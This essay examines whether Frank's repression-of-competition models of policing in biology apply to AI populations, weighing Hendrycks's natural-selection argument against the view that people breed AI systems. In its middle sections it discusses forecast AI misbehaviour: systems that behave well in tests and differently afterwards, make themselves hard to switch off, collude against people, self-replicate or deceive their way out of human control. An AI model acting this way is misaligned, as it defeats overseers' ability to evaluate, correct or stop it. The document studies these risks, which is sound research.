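# Repression-of-competition models and AI populations: which assumptions hold

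## What repression-of-competition models say and assume

Repression of competition is a process by which evolution can turn rivals into a cooperative group. In most groups in nature, whether genes in a genome, cells in a body or insects in a colony, a member can have more descendants either by raising the whole group's output or by taking a larger share of it from its neighbors. If some mechanism stops members from taking larger shares, a member can gain only by raising the group's output, and natural selection then favors members that help the group. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* lists policing, punishment, sanctions and the randomization of reproductive success among these mechanisms.

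Kin selection, the spread of a trait because it helps relatives who carry the same genes, is one explanation of cooperation. It works well among close relatives and poorly in mixed groups, yet some mixed groups hold together very well. In *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (2003), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank ranked repression beside kin selection as the second major force in the evolution of cooperation. He also wrote the simplest mathematical version of the idea, which later theorists have extended and criticized.

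The idea may be useful outside biology. Companies run large numbers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, sometimes many on one job, and the designer (the developer or operator who trains, copies, rewards and retires the systems) has considerable power to even out what each one gets. If the biology carried over, doing this should produce systems that work for the group. How much carries over depends on which of the models' assumptions hold for AI systems.

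### Fair meiosis and worker policing

An animal's chromosomes come in pairs, with one of each pair from its mother and one from its father. Meiosis is the cell division that makes gametes (eggs and sperm), and each gamete receives one chromosome from every pair. In fair meiosis, the two chromosomes of a pair have an equal chance of entering a gamete, so a chromosome leaves more copies only if the whole animal leaves more offspring. In the exceptions, called meiotic drive, a chromosome gets into more than half of the gametes and can spread through a population even if it has genes that harm its carriers.

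Egbert Leigh first saw the general principle in this. Leigh (1977) argued in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?* that selection can produce "honest meioses" that resist drive, and described the genome as a parliament of genes. A driving chromosome benefits only itself and the few genes that travel with it. The many other genes share the harm but not the gain, so selection favors any of them that suppresses the drive. Scott and West (2019) made the argument quantitative in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. They consider a gene that changes some trait of the organism, reduces the organism's offspring by a fraction k, and enters a fraction (1 + t)/2 of those offspring instead of one half. Such a gene spreads when k < t(1 − k). A suppressor elsewhere in the genome, which reduces the organism's offspring by a fraction s, spreads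 when s < k. So a gene with t = 0.5 and k = 0.2 spreads at first (0.2 is less than 0.4), entering three quarters of its carriers' offspring, until a suppressor with s below 0.2 arises. Genes that do only slight harm escape suppression, but they have little effect on the organism.

Honeybees are the standard example of policing, meaning repression that group members carry out at a cost to themselves. Worker bees do not mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that other workers remove these eggs. According to lecture slides from the University of Sussex, the experimenters took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one, moved both kinds into the cells where males grow, and put the comb into another hive. An hour later the queen-laid eggs remained, but many of the worker-laid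 eggs were gone.

Earlier experiments found that workers killed about 98 percent of worker-laid eggs but also about half of queen-laid ones, which would make policing very wasteful. Those experiments moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports a lower figure for queen-laid eggs left where the queen had put them. Over two days, workers wrongly removed 9.6 percent of those in drone (male) cells and 4.1 percent of those in worker cells. The queen refilled most of the emptied cells within three days.

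Relatedness is the usual explanation for why workers do this. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2. Her relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2m), where m is the effective number of males the queen mated with. This is 3/4 with one mate, 1/2 with two, and 0.3 with ten. Honeybee queens mate many times, and above two mates a worker passes on more of her genes by eating another worker's egg and leaving room for one of the queen's.

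*Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006) recounts a dispute over the evidence across species. In 2004, researchers at Lausanne compared 50 species and found no link between multiple mating and policing. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks then compared 90 species and found that workers' sons are about 100 times rarer where queens mate with several males, which supports the relatedness explanation. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes a rival explanation, the efficiency hypothesis, in which workers police each other because egg-laying workers reduce the colony's output. Both explanations can be true, but they differ on whether policing helps the colony or only changes whose sons it raises. Frank thinks honeybee policing mainly shifts reproduction from one class of bees to another, which need not by itself make the colony more productive.

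Other biologists extended the idea beyond genomes and insects. Richard Alexander applied it to human societies in 1979 and 1987. He argued that laws and customs such as socially imposed monogamy even out the chances to reproduce, and that societies with such rules do better in conflicts with other societies. Leo Buss applied it to animal bodies in 1987. A line of mutant cells that got into the eggs or sperm more often than its neighbors would spread even if it harmed the body, and Buss thought that animals set aside their reproductive cells early in development to stop this. John Maynard Smith accepted the logic but doubted that it applied to animal bodies. He replied that each animal grows from one cell, so its cells are nearly identical genetically and have almost nothing to compete over. Buss and Maynard Smith disagreed over whether close relatedness or the blocking of competition holds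 a group together, and Frank's equation includes both.

### Frank's equation

In the interview *Revisiting Frank 1995* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2019), Frank recalls that he came to the problem by working on why some parasites damage their hosts badly and others hardly at all. He began to think of the parasites inside one host as neighbors that draw on a common resource. *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank 1995) gave the first version of the equation. *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank 1996) added a cost of competing, and the 2003 paper restated the result in the form used here.

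The setting is a large population divided into small groups. Each member has two heritable traits. Its competitiveness, z, is the effort it puts into taking resources from its neighbors. Its policing, a, is what it spends on preventing anyone in the group from doing so. The capital letters Z and A are the group averages of these traits, and each average includes the member itself. Fitness, w, is a member's expected success in leaving descendants:

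w = (1 − ca − dz) × [A + (1 − A)z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

The factor 1 − ca − dz is the member's vigor, which falls by c for each unit of policing and by d for each unit of competitiveness.

The factor A + (1 − A)z/Z is the member's share of the group's resources, relative to an even share. Policing protects a fraction A of the resources from competition, and the members divide that fraction evenly. They compete for the remaining 1 − A, and a member with twice the average competitiveness gets twice the average share of it. If A is 0.5, that member gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 times an even share overall. If A is 1, every member gets an even share, however competitive it is.

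The factor 1 − (1 − A)Z is the success of the group as a whole. Competition lowers it, for example when members destroy eggs or when overgrazing leaves less for everyone the next season. Z is multiplied by 1 − A because only competition that escapes policing does damage.

Where the traits settle also depends on relatedness, r, the rate at which the group average Z rises when a member raises its own z. Z rises partly because the member belongs to the group and partly because relatives in the group tend to carry the same trait. In a group of ten unrelated members, one that raises its z by 0.1 raises Z by 0.01, so r = 0.1. In a group of clones, every member has the same trait, so Z rises as much as z and r = 1. Frank insists on counting the member itself because readers often suppose that unrelated members have r = 0. With n unrelated members, r is 1/n, the minimum.

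Take first a population with no policing (a and A are both 0) and no cost of competing (d = 0). The equation shrinks to

w = (z/Z) × (1 − Z)

Suppose everyone has the same z, and one member raises its own a little. Its share z/Z goes up at the rate (1 − r)/z, since the average partly catches up with it. The group's success, 1 − Z, goes down at the rate r. The share starts at 1 and the group's success at 1 − z, so the gain and the loss are equal when

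(1 − r)(1 − z)/z = r

which solves to z = 1 − r. Below that value it pays to compete harder, and above it to compete less. Average fitness in the population is then 1 − z, which is r. This is the tragedy of the commons in three symbols: members of low relatedness ruin the resource that they share, and only relatedness restrains them.

Now let a rare member appear that polices by a small amount a, in a population that has settled at z = 1 − r. Its group's average policing is ra, by the definition of relatedness. All members have the same competitiveness, so their shares are even and the middle factor is 1. The rare member's fitness is

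w = (1 − ca) × [1 − (1 − ra)(1 − r)]

With no policing this equals r. A little policing takes away c times that fitness, so the cost is cr per unit of a. It also raises the group's success by r(1 − r) per unit of a: the 1 − r is how much competition there is to stop, and the r is how far one member's effort moves the group average. Policing therefore spreads from zero when r(1 − r) is greater than cr, that is, when

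r < 1 − c

People were surprised that low relatedness should favor policing. The models predict this because a group of unrelated individuals starts with fitness near zero, so it loses little by giving up a fraction of that fitness, and it has plenty of competition to prevent.

In a group of ten unrelated members, r is 0.1. Without policing, their competitiveness settles at 0.9 and their fitness at 0.1, a tenth of what they would have if nobody competed. If policing has a cost of c = 0.2, it spreads, because r is below 1 − c = 0.8. A single member with a = 0.1 raises the group's average policing to 0.01, which lifts the group's success from 0.1 to 0.109. That member loses 2 percent of this to policing and ends with 0.1068, still more than the 0.1 of members in groups without policing. In a group of clones, r is 1, competitiveness is 0 and fitness is 1. Policing never spreads there, because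 there is no competition to repress and a member that polices only lowers its own fitness. At r = 0.9 and the same cost, the members' own restraint keeps competitiveness down to 0.1, and policing again fails to spread because r is above 0.8.

In the first case, the policing member gets 0.1068, while its nine neighbors, who benefit from the policing without doing any, get 0.109 each. Policing still spreads because the population contains many other groups, most of which do even worse. Theorists of punishment call this problem second-order defection, the temptation to cooperate but leave the enforcing to others. Frank resolves it the same way in a second model, where cooperative members expel cheaters after a first round of dealings and the group benefits only in a second round. Policing increases there when c < K(d − r)/(1 − d), where K is the weight of the second round and d now stands for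 the cost of cooperating. With K = 1, d = 0.5 and r = 0.1, policing increases when c is below 0.8.

### What members do once policing is in place

It would be natural to expect members under policing to give up competing. When competing costs nothing they do the reverse. Holding average policing at A and solving for z as before, with d = 0, gives

z = (1 − r)/[r + (1 − r)(1 − A)]

which rises with A. Frank compares it to the pressure inside a deep-sea fish, which bursts when someone brings it to the surface. Part of each member's competitive effort goes into getting past the police, and since the effort is free, selection keeps adding more. What falls is the competition that actually gets through, (1 − A)z. A cost of competing changes the picture, because a member pays for all of its competitiveness and gets a return on only part. The table works this out for the ten unrelated members, with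 policing held at four levels and c = 0.2.

| Average policing, A | Competitiveness when d = 0 | Competition that gets through, d = 0 | Group success, d = 0 | Competitiveness when d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Even if competing reduces fitness only slightly, competitiveness rises at first as policing increases, then falls once policing is strong. With d = 0, the group does very well at full policing (average fitness is 0.8 after subtracting each member's contribution to enforcement), but its members would compete far more than before if the policing stopped. The equation can therefore produce a group in which competition is blocked but members are not disposed to cooperate.

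The equation also lets a member refrain from competing and police others, but it has no third trait for actively helping the group produce more. Frank's broader claim is that members who cannot outdo their neighbors will come to invest in the group. That claim requires a further step, in which selection shifts the saved effort into useful work. Frank wrote in 2003 that nobody had demonstrated this step empirically in honeybees.

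### How well the result stands up

Two groups of theorists have criticized the equation. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, objected first to how it counts the cost of policing. Because the cost multiplies a member's fitness, it shrinks when selfishness has already lowered fitness. They dropped this feature and found that selection favors policing only at intermediate relatedness. The derivation above shows why. If policing took a fixed amount c off fitness instead of a fraction, it would spread when r(1 − r) > c. With c = 0.2, that holds for r between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. The ten strangers, at r = 0.1, would never start to police, because the first to do so would gain 0.09 per unit and lose 0.2. So the theory's best-known result, that strangers are the most likely to police, depends on treating the cost as a fraction of fitness, a choice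 biologists would have to justify case by case.

They also questioned whether policing can restore everything that selfishness destroys. If some of the loss is permanent, full policing does not evolve. When relatives stay close and compete for the same places, part of what a group gains is taken from its own members' prospects, which works against policing. Large group size also works against it. Policing is easier to maintain once common than to establish. They concluded that policing "may be harder to evolve than previously thought."

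Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, used Frank's equation but analyzed it differently. Frank looks for the trait values at which no small change increases fitness. Brandvain and Wade tracked gene frequencies in families of full and half siblings, and measured selection among families separately from selection within them. They found that selection among families against competitive genes is exactly twice as strong in full-sibling families as in half-sibling ones. For a given level of competition, higher relatedness also strengthens selection for policing, which is the opposite of the usual summary of Frank's result. Low relatedness favors policing only indirectly, by allowing more competition, which increases the benefit of policing.

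They also found that populations can stop far short of Frank's end point, with police and non-police coexisting indefinitely. New mutations can dislodge such a mixture, but the number of generations needed to reach the end point is on the order of the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of one in 100,000, that would be around ten billion generations, and they remark that few species last that long. Frank had given a related warning. He assumed that the two traits vary independently and that mutations have small effects, and he said that his analysis might not fully describe the dynamics otherwise.

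These criticisms do not overturn the central logic, but they narrow the conditions under which members of a group will come to police each other unaided. Frank treats cases where something other than the group's members does the policing separately, as domestication.

### Natural selection and the Price equation

Frank's equation gives fitness, but fitness alone does not produce evolution. In 1970, the American geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection. Its members must vary in some trait. The trait must be heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents in it more than they resemble the population at large. And members with different versions of the trait must differ in fitness, meaning how many offspring they leave. These conditions do not specify what the members are made of, and people have since asked whether many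 things besides organisms meet them.

George Price, working in London, published in the same year an equation that keeps the accounts. For a trait z, with w the number of descendants that each member leaves and w̄ the average of w, the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants. This term measures selection. In the other term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its descendants, and E averages this difference over all parents, weighting each in proportion to its descendants. This second term measures change in transmission, which includes mutation, learning, editing, and anything else that makes descendants differ from their parents.

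For example, suppose half of a population has z = 0 and leaves one descendant each, and the other half has z = 1 and leaves three. Average fitness is 2, the covariance is 0.5, and the selection term is 0.25. If every descendant inherits its parent's trait, the average trait rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because three of every four descendants come from the z = 1 half. But if one in three of the z = 1 half's descendants fails to inherit the trait, the transmission term is −0.25 and the average stays at 0.5, even though selection is just as strong. If everyone leaves the same number of descendants, the covariance is zero and any change in the trait comes entirely from transmission, and that change can still be fast and in a consistent direction.

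The equation is an identity that holds for any population in which descent can be traced. Explaining why the covariance has the value it does also requires a fitness function, such as Frank's. A two-level version of the equation divides the covariance into a part among groups and a part within them, much as Brandvain and Wade divide their gene frequencies.

### How an AI model is trained, stored and run

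The AI models now in general use are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The developer has the network predict each next piece of a large body of text, and an automatic procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a very large number of these shifts, the network predicts well. The developer then usually trains it further on example answers, people's judgments of its replies, or scored tasks, which shapes how it behaves toward users. The finished weights are a file that the developer can copy exactly, as often as it likes. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto suitable computers and supplies a text. Each conversation or task handled this way is an instance, and a popular model may have a very large number of instances running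 at once. They all use the same weights but differ in the text they have been given and what they have written since. An instance ordinarily doesn't change the weights, but it can affect a later model if the developer trains on a record of it.

### Five assumptions

Frank's result and the repression models built on it depend on five assumptions about the group and its members. Below, "the equalizer" means whoever or whatever evens out the members' shares.

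1. Members replicate differentially. Fitness in the equation is success in leaving descendants, and it depends on traits that the descendants inherit. If a member's competitiveness made no difference to how many copies of it came to exist, there would be no competition in the relevant sense for anything to repress.

2. The group has a fitness of its own that feeds back to its members. The factor 1 − (1 − A)Z multiplies the share of every member, so that a better group means more descendants for each of them, and the groups differ in success across the whole population. Take this away and the policing member in the group of ten is left with 0.1068 against its neighbors' 0.109, and policing dies out.

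3. The equalizer is a trait of the members and must repay its cost. The whole condition r < 1 − c is about repayment. It says when members will come to police each other, and gives no guidance on what happens if somebody from outside imposes equal shares for reasons of their own. Frank's nearest approach to that case, apart from domestication, is his finding that when members differ in resources the stronger ones take over most of the policing.

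4. Members evolve in response once something blocks competition. Equal shares stop members from gaining at each other's expense. For members to become helpful, selection has to go on acting on them afterward, favoring those that put their effort into the group, and the response can go the other way, as it does when competing is free.

5. All this happens in one population. The members that compete, those that police and those that benefit breed in a common pool, and the equation counts costs and benefits for all of them in the same unit, descendants. Relatedness has a meaning only because of this, since it measures how far the traits of a group follow the inherited trait of one of its own members.

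## The view that AI populations evolve by natural selection

Some researchers think that AI systems are becoming a Darwinian population, one that meets Lewontin's three conditions. If they are right, nearly all of the repression models' assumptions would hold for AI. AI systems would replicate differentially in a common population, and they would keep evolving after something blocked competition between them. Biologists could then ask when AI systems will start to police each other, as they do with bees. Only the assumption that a group has a fitness of its own would need separate evidence.

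### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks gave the best-known version of this view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents of the future (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) will probably be selfish.

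He calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His example is the liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both of them. An AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in the same sense.

Hendrycks uses Lewontin's three conditions to argue that natural selection applies to AI systems. On variation, he expects many AI systems rather than one, because users have different needs. A company will adapt a general model to its own work, for example, while an army will want a different system. Varied groups of systems also tend to predict more accurately than a single system, which gives developers a reason to keep several.

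Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and says it requires only that each generation resemble the one before. He points out that Price's equation requires no more than this. Copying a model's weights meets this requirement, as does modifying an older model or training a new one to imitate it. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked last time. Retention can hold even when progress is rapid, because only successive versions need to be alike.

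He takes a system's fitness to be how widely it spreads. In his view, fitness differs between AI systems because people adopt, copy and imitate some more than others. His example from outside AI is the web browser. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove, but users left it for better browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's own replacement now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. An AI system's fitness would rise if it were useful, only seemed useful, or were hard to switch off. If a company uses one system that is easy to deactivate and another that is tied into its daily operations, it is more likely to turn off the first, leaving the second to be copied.

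Hendrycks expects competition between firms to drive this selection, with firms that hand more decisions to AI outcompeting those that hold back. He imagines some firms telling their systems never to break the law and others telling them not to get caught. Systems with the weaker rule have more options, so they perform better and spread. He thinks competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to neural networks, which do more but are harder for their makers to understand. One careful firm can't stop the trend, because others will build less restrained systems.

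A small advantage is enough for a rule to spread if the advantage lasts. Suppose 10 percent of the agents in an industry have the weaker rule, and in each round of upgrades firms make an average of 1.1 copies of each of these agents and one copy of each strict agent. The weaker rule reaches about half the population after 23 rounds and about 90 percent after 46. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and he thinks several AI generations could pass within minutes.

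But suppose developers find and correct one in ten of the weak-rule copies. Each weak-rule agent then leaves an average of 0.99 copies that still have the weaker rule, so the rule slowly disappears even though firms still prefer the agents that have it. In Price's equation, the transmission term outweighs the selection term. Hendrycks doubts that developers could keep this up. He expects selection to favor systems that behave well in tests and differently afterward, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests. His conclusion therefore depends on people being poor at detecting the traits that selection favors, which is a much stronger assumption than Lewontin's three conditions.

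Hendrycks also asks whether the forces that make animals cooperate would make AI systems cooperate with people, and thinks they would mostly work against people. Kin selection would do little for people, because they are more closely related to cows than to any AI. (He states the rule for kin selection backwards, since helping spreads when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Group selection would favor groups made up only of AI systems once people no longer contributed anything. Reciprocity would fail at about the same point, because people would have nothing left to offer in return.

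Hendrycks's own proposal is closer to repression of competition. In what he calls an AI Leviathan, many AI systems would band together to stop any one of them from exploiting the rest. He borrows the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups restrained would-be tyrants in this way. The repression models call this policing. Hendrycks thinks it could fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, or if the members colluded against people. The danger of collusion also follows from the biology, because Frank's equation explains how members come to benefit their own group. A well-policed group of AI systems would benefit outsiders only if its own success depended on serving them.

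### Evolvable AI

Hendrycks wrote mostly about markets, while *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, starts from biology. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who wrote, with John Maynard Smith, a standard work on the major transitions in evolution. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

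They distinguish two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as fit and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. Hendrycks's competing firms fall somewhere between the two, because people make each decision to copy a system but nobody decides what the whole population becomes.

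Müller and colleagues see AI research moving toward open-ended evolution. The trends they cite include evolutionary searches for better models and better prompts (the written instructions a model receives), learning rules that improve themselves, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AI-written code for robots and software. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* describes one such prompt search. The researchers kept a language model fixed and evolved a population of prompts for scoring people's answers to a psychological test. The language model altered and combined the prompts, and the researchers chose the measure of fitness. They stopped when fitness had improved by less than 1 percent over ten generations. The prompts varied, inherited traits and competed, but humans set the goal and ended the process, so this belongs to the breeder scenario.

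Other systems change themselves while they work. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run and can be combined with updates to the underlying model. The evidence on how far such methods go is mixed. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the major AI companies are investing heavily in self-evolving agents, but finds that most self-improvement loops soon stop producing gains.

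### What evolution does inside a computer

The prediction of cheating and parasitism rests largely on biology and on experiments in digital evolution, in which computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors. In Avida, the platform researchers use most, these programs compete for memory and processor time. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains that these conditions meet the requirements for natural selection.

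*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how programs evolved in Tierra, an older system written by the ecologist Tom Ray. Shorter programs spread because they copied themselves faster. Then came parasites, which needed other programs to reproduce, and later parasites of the parasites and programs with immunity. Cooperation between programs also appeared. Ray had designed none of these strategies.

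*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes an experiment that began with a single hand-written program that copied other programs. Short parasites arose almost immediately and spread because copying them took less time. In models and laboratory experiments of this kind, parasites drive the population extinct unless it is divided into compartments or spread out in space.

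Frank's equation gives the same result. A well-mixed population is in effect one very large group, so relatedness is close to zero, and without policing, average fitness is too. Compartments help because they divide the population into many smaller groups, where a parasite harms its own group and groups with fewer parasites do better.

Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. The experiments support this for programs that copy themselves, but less well for systems that something else copies. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* draws this distinction within neuroevolution, a technique for evolving neural networks in which a separate algorithm usually copies and mutates each network. A parasite in Tierra spreads by exploiting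 another program's copying code, but a network copied by a separate algorithm has no such code to exploit. The forecast of cheating therefore applies to the ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems gain some control over their own reproduction.

### Why they expect control to fail

A breeder who controls reproduction completely has little to fear from this. But when control is imperfect, selection most strongly favors whatever allows escape from it, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, in which Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announced the paper. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way, and pests to pesticides.

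AI would be harder to control than farm animals because developers select for cognitive ability, which also helps a system deceive people and escape. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect farmers' control over their reproduction.

Evolution could also be faster in AI than in animals, because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve by design without waiting for a useful mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, since a language model could work out which abilities it needed to replicate and then find code that provided them.

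None of this requires human-level intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the trio's suggestion that the threshold of complexity at which AI can keep evolving to become more complex may matter more than human-level intelligence.

### Their remedies as repression by an outsider

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that it does not favor deception and loss of control. These measures amount to repression of competition, with humans as the equalizer.

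Gating replication means humans decide which systems get copied. If they also ensure that no system gains copies at another's expense, the effect is the same as full policing in Frank's equation. Reshaping selection plays the role of d, the cost of competing, because it penalizes cheaters.

Developers can influence inheritance by treating model variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh's examples of variants are adapters (small sets of added weights), fine-tunes (models trained further) and merges (combinations of several models' weights). A developer that records which variant descends from which can trace a harmful trait and stop passing it on.

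The members use none of their own resources on these controls, so Frank's condition for policing to spread no longer matters. A developer could impose the same controls on clones or on unrelated systems.

According to the institute's announcement, the authors want human control of reproduction to be "absolute and complete", and Frank's results help explain why. When competing carries no penalty, members respond to stronger policing by competing harder, because any remaining gap in policing becomes more valuable to them. Among the ten unrelated members, a small penalty reversed this response only once policing was strong. If AI systems did evolve in response to controls, weak controls could therefore make matters worse even if cheating carried a penalty, and strong controls would work much better with a penalty than without one.

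### How near the ecosystem scenario is

Boudry also published a commentary on the paper, in which he accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the paper had exaggerated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*, which appeals partly to the precautionary principle. As the 1992 Rio Declaration states it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that nobody should sound very sure about the timescale, because developers disclose little and AI progress can accelerate itself.

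This argument for acting early gives no evidence that AI populations evolve, and planning for the most pessimistic expert's forecast gives that expert a great deal of influence. They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but they drew on his paper in making their argument, so the agreement is only partly independent.

They are more cautious about present systems. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, and say that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They say deception could also lead there, if a system used its leverage over people to gain the ability to replicate. They had earlier compared the danger to the outbreak of COVID-19 in Wuhan. In the reply they concede that the virus had evolved in animals before it reached people, whereas evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps". They think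 the two cases are alike in that scientists knew the possible routes to disaster in advance, and stricter rules could have restricted them.

Müller and colleagues claim that researchers already use evolutionary methods and that some present systems can copy themselves. The ecosystem scenario, with its parasites and loss of control, is a forecast. Hendrycks also writes mainly about future systems. He claims that AI designs in his own time pass from one generation to the next, that some spread more than others, and that competition has reduced safety. He predicts that selfish agents will come to dominate, which he calls likely but not certain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, is more categorical: "The conditions for natural selection apply to AIs."

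Hendrycks thinks the only open question is how intense selection will be, but almost everything he fears depends on that intensity. Lewontin's conditions can hold even when developers' own revisions, rather than selection, account for nearly all of the change in a population.

Rana and Singh want regulators to measure how close a given system has come to evolving by natural selection. They would assess whether it can create new instances on its own, whether later versions inherit its prompts, memories or code, whether it can generate variation, whether rewards or market performance select among the variants, and how much access it has to the outside world. They would also require developers to keep lineage records and forbid systems to acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves unsupervised. The properties matter in combination. An agent that rewrites its own memory can change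 a great deal, but it becomes part of an evolving population only if inherited differences lead some versions to leave more copies than others.

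## The view that AI systems are bred or revised, not naturally selected

Other writers accept most of this biology but doubt that it describes AI development. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that people breed AI systems, much as they breed dogs. Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology, thinks that selection in machine learning acts on designs and methods, and that whole systems don't have to survive. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks that present AI systems improve without reproducing. Boudry quotes Drexler in support of his own view, but the three positions differ in how much they leave for the repression models to explain.

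### Darwinian spaces

Replying to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. The conditions do not specify where variation comes from or why some variants leave more copies than others, so bred dogs meet them just as wild animals do.

They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who asked in 2009 how typical a given case of natural selection is. He places each population in an abstract "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that populations have to varying degrees. Populations in one region are paradigmatic, or textbook, cases of natural selection, while others are marginal cases that barely qualify.

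One dimension is the fidelity of copying, which must be high enough for traits to last but low enough for errors to supply new ones. Another is reproductive specialization, or whether some parts, such as eggs and sperm, reproduce on behalf of the rest. A third is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness, so a population can improve in small steps. A fourth is how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck. Boudry and Friederich's marginal cases include slime molds, which have no clear division between reproductive and other cells, and empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without mutating.

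Boudry and Friederich add features of their own on which AI development departs from the textbook case.

| Feature | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Mostly designers, who can partly predict the effects |
| Size of changes | Small | Often large, including new designs from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many lineages, including competitors' |
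| Selection | Blind | People choosing for their own purposes |

Cells copy DNA with about one error in 100,000 letters, and repair reduces this to at most one in ten billion. A developer can copy weights with no errors, so copying alone produces no variation. New traits come from what developers do next, such as further training. Critics point out that Hendrycks does not make clear which kind of mutation he expects.

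Inheritance across lineages also weakens selection. If one company publishes a better method, its rivals can adopt it, so the method spreads without the first company's models replacing anyone else's. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, but Boudry and Friederich expect such borrowing to be especially common in AI, where some companies release their models openly.

Proponents of this view think the most important feature is who does the selecting, because an intelligent selector would decide what counts as success even if variation were random.

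### Domestication

Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but think it greatly affects which traits evolve. In their view, Hendrycks's definition covers breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection.

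Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is human control of reproduction. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle. People also bred fighting dogs for aggression, so the result depends on what the breeder wants. By this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. An army that selected AI systems for lethality would also be domesticating them, which is why they warn against reading "domesticated" as "safe".

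Biologists do not agree that domestication requires human control of breeding. In an exchange in a Royal Society journal, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accepted a critic's remark that their definition of domestication erases the line between domesticated species and those that merely live around people. People don't control the breeding of most animals in the second group, such as house mice. This dispute does not undermine the argument about AI, which relies on human control of breeding and doesn't need the word "domestication".

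Competition between firms is harder to reconcile with this view, because it can produce results that no firm wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition strengthens whatever buyers, regulators and courts reward. They argue that it made flying safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators demanded it. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades.

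Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few known failures, such as loss of coolant, while a general AI system can fail in many ways that nobody has listed. AI systems are also opaque to the engineers who build them. Boudry and Friederich think that both problems make AI less safe but don't make selection favor selfishness.

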